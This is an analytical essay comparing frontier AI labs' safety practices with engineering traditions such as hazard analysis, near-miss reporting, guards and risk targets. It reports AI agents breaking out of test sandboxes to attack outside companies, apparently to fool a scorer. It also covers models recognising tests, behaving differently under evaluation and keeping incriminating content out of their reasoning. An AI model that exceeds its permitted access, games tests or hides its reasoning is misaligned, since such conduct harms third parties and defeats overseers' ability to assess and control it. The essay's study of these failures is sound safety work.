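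The thesis doesn't require a deliberate plot, because it includes the possibility that developers weakened safety principles "purposely or inadvertently". It can still be tested, because if self-interest drove the changes, companies should have dropped the practices that constrain them and kept the ones that don't. Self-interest explains the missing risk targets well, since a target could force a company to hold back a product. It is a poor explanation for the missing hazard analysis, because Google's STPA pilot took little staff time and a company can keep the results to itself.

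OpenAI's lobbying doesn't settle the question of motive either, since a company may sincerely want rules and still prefer mild ones. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But OpenAI has also backed Californian bills on independent safety assessment and on standards for AI auditors, and says it wants national requirements.

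### Separate training

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that the borrowing came late because software engineers and computer scientists dominated the field and used the concepts they knew. Dobbe calls wider use of safety management "long overdue" but finds the delay unsurprising, because new technologies have often taken decades to acquire safety standards.

Dobbe was replying to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts published the week before. The review defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs, which Dobbe thinks confuses safety with reliability. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still be dangerous if its owner uses it to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that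 "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing where people will use it.

By early 2025, the field's main international review had recommended system safety approaches, but not in its executive summary.

Researchers also came to AI safety with different worries. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces one tradition to conventional safety science and finds it in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for independent audits. It traces the other to cybernetics, the early study of control and communication in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) traces this second tradition to science fiction instead. On either account, people in the second tradition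 worried first about what machines might do on their own, so a method for analysing chemical plants would not have seemed an obvious source of help.

If separate training explains the delay, the methods should arrive when safety engineers do. That is roughly what happened when Khlaaf worked on Codex. People with nothing to sell were also unfamiliar with system safety, since Raji and Dobbe didn't cite Leveson in their 2020 criticism of the field. But separate training can't explain why OpenAI's later frameworks left out a method its own researchers had already used.

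### Speed, and who pays for failure

Kroll and colleagues studied past disasters and found that people had usually known about the danger beforehand, but the way the organisation worked had kept it from acting. They list six recurring faults: underestimating risk, rewarding growth over caution, working in a permanent rush, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe system, and leaving operators to take the blame.

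One example is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk staff ran a stress test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the bank responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its customers rushed to withdraw their money. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring seem to have received a similar response.

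Former OpenAI staff also blame speed. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). David Robinson, whose resignation became public in October 2026, is a more unexpected critic because he led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he blames the recent failures on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". He wants AI companies to work like the nuclear and aviation industries, with enough redundant safeguards that one human error can't cause a disaster.

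Robinson describes OpenAI as a company that "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), which is close to the "fly-fix-fly" approach that the Pentagon abandoned in 1969. He also thinks the companies lack knowledge, writing that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Robinson's essay gives one person's view, but he drafted the policy, so he has less reason than an outsider to exaggerate its weaknesses.

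OpenAI's leaders don't defend haste in public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes.

Software companies do slow down when failure costs them money. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Its main tool is the *error budget*. If a team promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once that downtime is used up, the team delays new features. Senior managers can often overrule the delay, but they must then go through a formal review of what happened.

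An outage hurts the company at once, so its managers have a reason to agree to such a rule in advance. When someone misuses a model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. This difference probably explains more of the delay than any change in vocabulary. It would also explain why Google's engineers have used STPA mainly to prevent outages. A company can also neglect safety engineering without redefining it. Uber's self-driving division, for example, had no safety department even though the car industry had detailed standards.

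### Five losses and the failures that match them

The table lists five practices that critics say frontier AI companies left out or adopted late. For each, it shows where the practice was already in use and an early proposal to apply it to AI. Because a missing practice does not necessarily cause harm, the table also shows whether a documented failure matches its absence.

| Practice | Already in use in | Early proposal for AI | Matching failure |
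|---|---|---|---|
| Structured hazard finding | Chemical plants | The Codex study, 2022 | Partial: OpenAI's test agents shared a package store in 2026 |
| Safety work on training and internal use | British defence | Buhl and colleagues, 2024 | Clear: the July 2026 attack began in an internal test |
| Numerical risk targets | Nuclear power and aviation | Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | None |
| Independent assessment | European railways | White House Blueprint, 2022 | Partial: Anthropic overlooked an intrusion by Claude for months |
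| Near-miss reporting | Aviation and medicine | Dobbe, 2022 | Probable: OpenAI didn't act on what a team saw in May 2026 |

Neglecting internal use did the clearest harm. OpenAI's policy allowed the company to test an unreleased model with the customer safeguards off. If OpenAI had started a safety case at the concept stage, as British defence engineers do, it would have had to justify running such a test at all. The attack exposed another company's private code, though nobody is known to have been hurt.

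Near-miss reporting is the next best supported. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as when the agents first accessed the internet in May. Kroll and colleagues describe schemes in aviation and medicine that protect people who report hazards, so that the organisation can learn before an accident. It isn't clear whether word of the agents' message board reached the OpenAI leaders who handled the July intrusion. If it did, poor judgement was a bigger problem at the company than poor reporting.

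We can only guess whether companies would have benefited from sharing near misses with one another. Anthropic, for example, learned of Claude's January 2026 intrusion into an outside system too late to warn OpenAI. According to Axios, OpenAI is now writing a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Such a policy would miss many useful warnings if it covers only incidents that have already caused harm.

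The evidence on finding hazards is mixed. A diagram of the control structure would probably have exposed the danger of the shared package store. But by late May some of OpenAI's staff had watched agents misuse the store, so from then on the company's problem was how to act on a known hazard. An analysis earlier in the year might have prevented the attack, but there is no way to check.

Independent assessment has at least one documented benefit. Anthropic found the January intrusion only because it was assembling transcripts for METR, which is good evidence that preparing for outside scrutiny uncovers things a company has missed. But nothing published indicates that finding the intrusion sooner would have prevented any harm.

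No known failure happened because a risk target was missing. The on-call staff who let the June test continue are unlikely to have decided differently if OpenAI had promised to allow fewer than one catastrophe per 1,000 years. The documented harm is to accountability, because outsiders can't tell how much risk a company accepts when it calls the risk "low".

The most serious harm that Khlaaf and Myers West predict is that misleading terms will lead officials to approve unsafe military systems. This is also conjecture for now, because they argue from what such terms can do rather than from a particular approval that went wrong. They point out that company secrecy and military classification both hide how these systems perform, so the lack of a public example is only weakly reassuring.

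### What engineering failed to prevent

Boeing worked in an industry with hazard analysis, numerical targets and a powerful regulator, and two of its 737 MAX airliners still crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new subsystem repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Kroll and colleagues write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this subsystem. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't explain the differences to pilots.

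Comparing a new design with one that has proved safe is a legitimate method, and Europe's railway rules allow it. The method fails when the two designs differ in a way that affects safety. AI companies take the same risk when they rely on experience with an earlier model to judge a new one.

The crashes show that AI companies could adopt all five practices and still have a disaster, particularly if they kept the same commercial pressures. But aviation authorities then grounded the 737 MAX for well over a year, and Boeing couldn't overrule them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume.

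### What the critics missed

Some of the critics were wrong about an important hazard. In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed concern about models acting autonomously as "speculative". Kroll and colleagues declined to treat AI as a potential disaster in its own right, or to consider dangers from systems not yet built. In July 2026, about 700 agents joined an attack on a real company, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. An analyst who had ruled out autonomous behaviour as speculative would have left out the main hazard.

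Kroll and colleagues object mainly to treating AI as a danger separate from the organisation around it. Their position holds up better than Khlaaf and Myers West's, since the July attack also depended on decisions by OpenAI's staff, such as resuming the tests.

AI safety researchers had described the agents' apparent motive ten years earlier. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cheats by switching off its camera, much as the agents apparently aimed to fool the scorer. Engineers developed their older hazard methods for parts such as valves, which don't change their behavior to pass an inspection. Robinson also warns that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once people are using them.

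Fearnley and Habli treat loss of control over AI as an extension of the traditional definition of "safety". The extension added a real hazard that engineers had little reason to study under the old definition. A good analysis of the July tests would have needed a safety engineer to ask what connected the sandboxes and an AI researcher to ask why an agent might try to leave one.

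## Where general-purpose AI departs from the engineering tradition

An AI company can justify leaving out an engineering method if the method depends on something its models lack. AI researchers and engineers point to six differences between general-purpose AI and older machines. People can use a model for almost anything, and nobody can fully specify how it should behave. It learns its behaviour, so engineers can't trace a failure to a faulty part. It may recognise a test and act differently. A user, or the model itself, may cause harm on purpose. The worst outcomes have never happened, and people might not be able to recover from them.

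General-purpose AI departs from the engineering tradition because its behaviour is learned, it can recognise tests, and it could cause irreversible catastrophe. Unbounded use and deliberate harm differ only in degree from problems that engineers already handle. The objection about specifications is mistaken.

Some gaps in frontier AI practice have little to do with these departures from the engineering tradition. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, lists 39 unsolved problems, sorted into three types.

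| Type of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with established risk management | 19 | Identifying events that have never happened before |
| Poor application of methods that people agree on | 12 | Planning for foreseeable misuse |
| No scientific consensus | 8 | Removing a dangerous ability so that it stays removed |

Nearly a third of the problems therefore need better practice more than new science. The 19 conflicts probably make the technology look more unusual than it is, because some of them come from companies' own choices, such as judging risk by capability instead of harm.

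### Bloomfield and Rushby's four questions

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) approach frontier AI as outsiders who have spent their careers on systems such as aircraft controls. They ask four questions about any critical system.

Software poses no hazard until it is part of a larger system, so the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software alone. An AI company that studies only its model has defined the system too narrowly, because a bad update to the service built around the model could also cause harm.

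Bloomfield and Rushby regard how good a general-purpose AI system has to be as a social and political decision. They also think AI companies concentrate too much on extreme outcomes. If a chatbot has a billion users, a less extreme harm that affects one user in a million still reaches a thousand people.

Engineers need different methods of design and checking, not just more effort, to turn an everyday product into a safety-critical one with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. A rate that low is far outside anyone's personal experience.

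In older industries, engineers decide how much to trust a system using what Bloomfield and Rushby call theories, accepted reasons for getting "from something measured to something useful". For example, engineers can run a thorough kind of software test, find no errors, and conclude that the program contains no unreachable code. An AI company might measure that its model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but it has no accepted theory for predicting from that result how the model will respond to a determined attacker next month. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this lack of an accepted theory a central weakness of AI assurance, and they think random tests and red-teaming give very low confidence without one.

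They also divide aircraft safety engineering into eight steps.

| Step | Example for an autopilot |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The aircraft, its sensors, the weather and the pilots |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the aircraft at a chosen altitude |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
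| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | Ask what happens if one sensor gives a false reading |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Write down the control logic |
| 7. Verify that the finished system meets its requirements | Review and test the code |
| 8. Make the assurance case | Argue that the other steps are enough |

For general-purpose models, steps 1 to 5 are hard because the developer doesn't know how people will use the model. Steps 6 and 7 are hard for any system that learns, because nobody understands in detail how it produces a given answer.

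### Use without boundaries

A self-driving car operates within a mapped area and a speed limit, but a language model may plan a holiday in one conversation and write hospital software in the next. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that safety has no meaning outside a defined setting, so a company can't call its model safe unless it can name that setting.

McDermid and colleagues use the example of a humanoid robot to show that safety controls depend on where a system is used. A robot that helps frail people in a care home must limit the force it uses when it touches them. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, who need to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. An engineer who assessed the robot without considering where it would be used could miss both controls. McDermid and colleagues call assessment in a particular use "downstream" safety, and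 the frontier companies' work on the model itself "upstream" safety.

| | Upstream: the model | Downstream: the application |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | Measure abilities, then refine the model | Trace how faults lead to failures |
| Source of risk | What the model can do | Hazards in a particular use |
| Main controls | Testing, red-teaming, further training and filters | Redundancy, diversity and very reliable parts |

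The best argument for treating AI differently is that a company has to decide whether to release a model before most of its uses exist. Engineers partly address this problem with the *design basis event*, the worst credible event that a plant must withstand. If a nuclear plant can survive the largest credible tsunami, its engineers don't need to list every smaller one. The AI companies' concern with biological weapons and cyberattacks looks similar, but Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody has explained how the companies chose these cases. Misuse also varies in many more ways than tsunamis do, so a few extreme cases may not cover the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby would add some representative everyday applications and take each through the full engineering process.

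The two kinds of assessment could also share their results. Upstream researchers know that models often fail when conditions differ from their training data, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using this knowledge as a prompt in a downstream hazard study. For example, a team moving a self-driving car from France to Germany would ask whether the road signs differ, whether matching signs mean the same thing, and whether the German signs are large enough for the car to detect at the same distance. The safety case that McDermid and colleagues propose has one module for the general model and others for its specialised version, the complete system and the ethical trade-offs.

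Unbounded use is a matter of degree. A hospital can define a domain for its own product, and an AI company controls its laboratory, its user accounts and the tools it connects to a model. OpenAI had chosen the tasks, the sandboxes and the network for its July 2026 tests, so the lack of a boundary doesn't excuse what happened in them. The argument that use is unbounded is much stronger for a model whose weights anyone can download.

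### No full specification of right behaviour

No document could list the right response to every request. Ziosi and colleagues add that people disagree about which values a model should follow, and that a company's profit motive may influence which ones it chooses.

Engineers have never had complete specifications, though. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from failing to verify that the system met its requirements. They attribute all the accidents to an earlier step, when engineers should have noticed that the requirements didn't deal with every hazard. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are their main example, because the engineers hadn't dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

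A safety requirement also only has to rule out certain outcomes, not describe good behaviour in full. Some of these outcomes are easy to state for AI. For example, an agent being tested must not attack computers outside the test.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested how much it helps to write such a rule down, with results published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The clearer instruction cut the rate about thirtyfold, but Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it might behave differently on a real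 network.

Two violations in 500 would still be far too many for a critical system, but they are failures to follow a rule someone had already written.

Rules about speech are harder to write than rules about actions. The same chemistry question may come from a student or a poisoner, and a rule that depends on the asker's purpose is hard to enforce. Still, the claim that AI departs from engineering because it lacks a full specification is mistaken, and it may discourage companies from writing the partial rules they could write now.

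"Guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that aims for mathematical proof, has a related weakness. It needs a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that these cover only three of their eight steps and omit hazard analysis and requirements checking, where engineers fail most often.

### Learned behaviour and the missing causal model

Safety engineering depends on tracing causes. An engineer can trace how a stuck valve raises the pressure until a tank bursts, and can read a program line by line. Nobody can trace causes this way through the billions of learned weights in a general-purpose AI model.

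Researchers know something about how models go wrong. McDermid and colleagues compare general mechanisms such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, to the physics behind mechanical failures. But an engineer who understands corrosion can estimate when a particular pipe will leak, while an AI researcher can't say which task will trigger reward hacking in a particular model.

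Examining a model's internal activity may eventually help. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that it had recognised a test without mentioning it, then studied the effect of suppressing those signs. This provides causal evidence that ordinary testing can't, but it concerns one property of one model and falls far short of a map of faults and failures.

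Fault trees and failure mode analysis can't be applied inside a general-purpose AI model because its weights aren't separate parts with known ways of failing. Code review can't verify learned behaviour. Safety integrity levels are also hard to apply to the model itself, because training has no established equivalent of the rigour developers bring to ordinary software.

The engineering methods that still apply to general-purpose AI treat the model as a component nobody fully understands and rely on assurance from outside it. STPA analyses the commands and feedback around the model. Another option is a *guard*, a simple and highly reliable device that checks what a less trustworthy component does. Operators can keep a reactor core within safe limits by watching a few quantities such as flow and pressure, just as doctors can learn a lot about a patient from temperature, pulse and breathing without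 knowing the state of every cell.

Guards work best where checking an action is easier than choosing it. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay invoices. A short conventional program could block any payment above £500 or to an unknown account, and engineers could verify that program without understanding the agent. But no short program can tell whether an answer about virology is dangerous, or whether 10,000 lines of code contain a deliberate weakness. A company would need another model for that, which would also be hard to verify and could fail for the same reason as the first (a common-cause failure).

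Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or diverse backup systems in the company frameworks they examined in 2024. They compared the companies' reliance on adjusting the model itself to putting a fox in charge of the henhouse. The comparison is less fair now that OpenAI and Google use separate monitors and containment, though many of those monitors are also models.

### Models that recognise tests

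The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers installed this software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

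The problem was already obvious in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it and told them it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. In mid-October, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail, murder or frame someone. The company did not trust the results to be "representative" of behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

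*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested roughly 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and to how the model worded them, which makes the figure less alarming.

To make its tests of Astra more realistic, OpenAI built them from 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given earlier models. Astra completed the last turn of each conversation while another model imitated the computer's responses. When OpenAI showed a model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real, the model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations.

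Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The tests Astra recognised could distort its result only slightly. If Astra behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, all 34 flags would come from the other 90.4% of tasks, and its true rate would be 0.069% instead of the measured 0.063%.

Silent recognition could distort the results far more. If Astra silently recognised 90% of the tasks as tests and behaved well in all of them, its true rate of misbehaviour would be ten times the measured rate. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, so the absence of comments about being tested is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model hasn't recognised a test.

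The difficulty is worse in staged tests of extreme behaviour, which are harder to make realistic than tests of everyday coding. Before Astra's release, Apollo Research tested it for deception and sabotage. Transformer, an AI policy publication, quotes Apollo's conclusion that, given how often Astra recognised the tests, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

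*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo which suggest that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they added reasoning about being tested. A model may still notice a test and behave exactly as it would anyway, but these results make that less likely to be true in general.

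Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes between ways a model may interpret a test, and finds that a model is more likely to comply with a request it sees as a test of its abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured. If a company reports only how often its model mentioned a test, readers cannot tell whether the results are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

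*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* explains how training can turn an evident failure into a hidden one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligent AI, published the review as the personal view of its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices it at once, while a flat spare may stay hidden until it is needed. If a test tempts a model to deceive and the model does so, the failure is evident. If developers then train the model to pass that test, it may become honest or get better at hiding its deception, and they can no longer use the test to tell which.

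General-purpose AI departs from the engineering tradition in that a model can recognize when it is being tested, which undermines statistical testing most. The formula that turns failure-free miles into a maximum failure rate assumes that test conditions resemble real use. If a model behaves differently in tests, running more of them only gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate under test conditions. SOTIF's method for limiting unknown hazards has the same weakness.

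Controls that don't depend on the model's good behaviour still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. An agent without a network connection can't reach the internet, whether or not it detects a test. Monitoring real use also still works, much as measuring emissions on the road exposed Volkswagen's cheating in laboratory tests, though a model may learn to recognise the monitoring too.

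### Deliberate harm

Bloomfield and Rushby define safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world. General-purpose AI mixes the two. When a criminal tricks a chatbot into helping with an attack, a security failure leads to harm to other people.

Engineers in dangerous industries already combine safety and security. British government guidance on combining them has the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". Nuclear regulators use a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers a plant must be able to resist, alongside the design basis event. An AI company could likewise state, for example, that its safeguards must withstand a skilled group with six months and 1,000 accounts. Outsiders could then judge whether the company had assumed a strong enough attacker.

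Engineers are less familiar with harm that the model itself pursues, because they normally assume that their own components aren't working against them. Ziosi and colleagues observe that "threat modelling" in computer security means studying threats to a system, but in frontier AI it sometimes means studying threats from one. In July 2026 OpenAI needed both kinds of threat modelling, because its agents attacked OpenAI's own computers as well as Hugging Face's.

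The closest precedent is the dishonest employee. Banks limit what each clerk can do and require a second person to approve large transfers. These measures suit AI agents too, provided the second approver isn't a copy of the first, since a copy might share its aims. Similarly, McDermid and colleagues consider safety arguments that defer to AI advisers especially prone to shared failures unless the adviser is a different model with different training data.

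Deliberate harm is therefore a difference of degree from the engineering tradition, but it requires safety and security staff to work on the same analysis and to include the company's own model in the list of possible attackers.

### No record and no recovery

The MIRI review compares the risk from AI with the risks that other industries accept. A well-run refinery tolerates about a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a given hazard kills someone. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. For AI, the review uses a 2023 survey of experts, whose median answer put the chance of human extinction at 5% to 10%.

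These figures aren't directly comparable. The survey figure reflects opinions about the whole field over an unspecified period, while the refinery figure covers one hazard for one year. The reviewer acknowledges much of this. But the gap is so wide that even a large correction would leave the estimated risk from AI above the level accepted at a refinery.

Engineers have worked without a record of disasters before. The 1975 reactor study estimated the chance of a core melt before Three Mile Island, using fault trees and data on how often pumps and valves fail. AI companies have no equivalent data, partly because they lack a causal model, but they can learn from smaller incidents. Anthropic says it raised its risk rating in August 2026 because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how closely such incidents are related to the disasters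 that worry people most.

Frequent new models shorten the record further. Companies often check only whether a model adds much risk compared with its predecessor or competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can let total risk rise unnoticed. If a company accepts a 10% increase with each release, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would prevent this. European transport rules similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

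The possibility of a catastrophe with no recovery is a real departure from the engineering tradition, while the lack of a record and the pace of change are differences of degree. Bloomfield and Rushby describe four states of a critical system: working normally, in error, safely stopped, and failed with a loss. Engineers plan for recovery from each of the last three. Most AI failures fit this scheme, including the July attack, which OpenAI stopped and Hugging Face survived. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would not fit, because recovery would be impossible.

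Learning from accidents is useless for such outcomes, and a target of one event in a given number of years cannot be checked against experience. The MIRI reviewer cites a similar problem from the Manhattan Project. Some scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was above 3 in a million. The scientists understood the physics well enough to calculate that chance, whereas AI researchers have no comparable theory.

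The reviewer estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a huge investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. At best, the two together would reduce a 5% risk to 1 in 20,000, which is still about 17 times Compton's limit. These are rough guesses, but they explain why the reviewer would rather not build superintelligence until researchers understand how to do it safely.

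The most useful engineering method left is to make the catastrophe impossible by design. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough of the right material. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument much stronger than any calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely. An AI company could get closer to this kind of safety by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that this works for complex scientific knowledge but not for simpler tendencies such as abusive language. It may therefore help against biological weapons, but it would do little about a model that develops its own aims.

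Companies can also be stricter about decisions they can't reverse. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether the company could recover from it. If a model runs only on a company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within minutes. It can't take back published weights, so it should demand much better evidence before releasing them.
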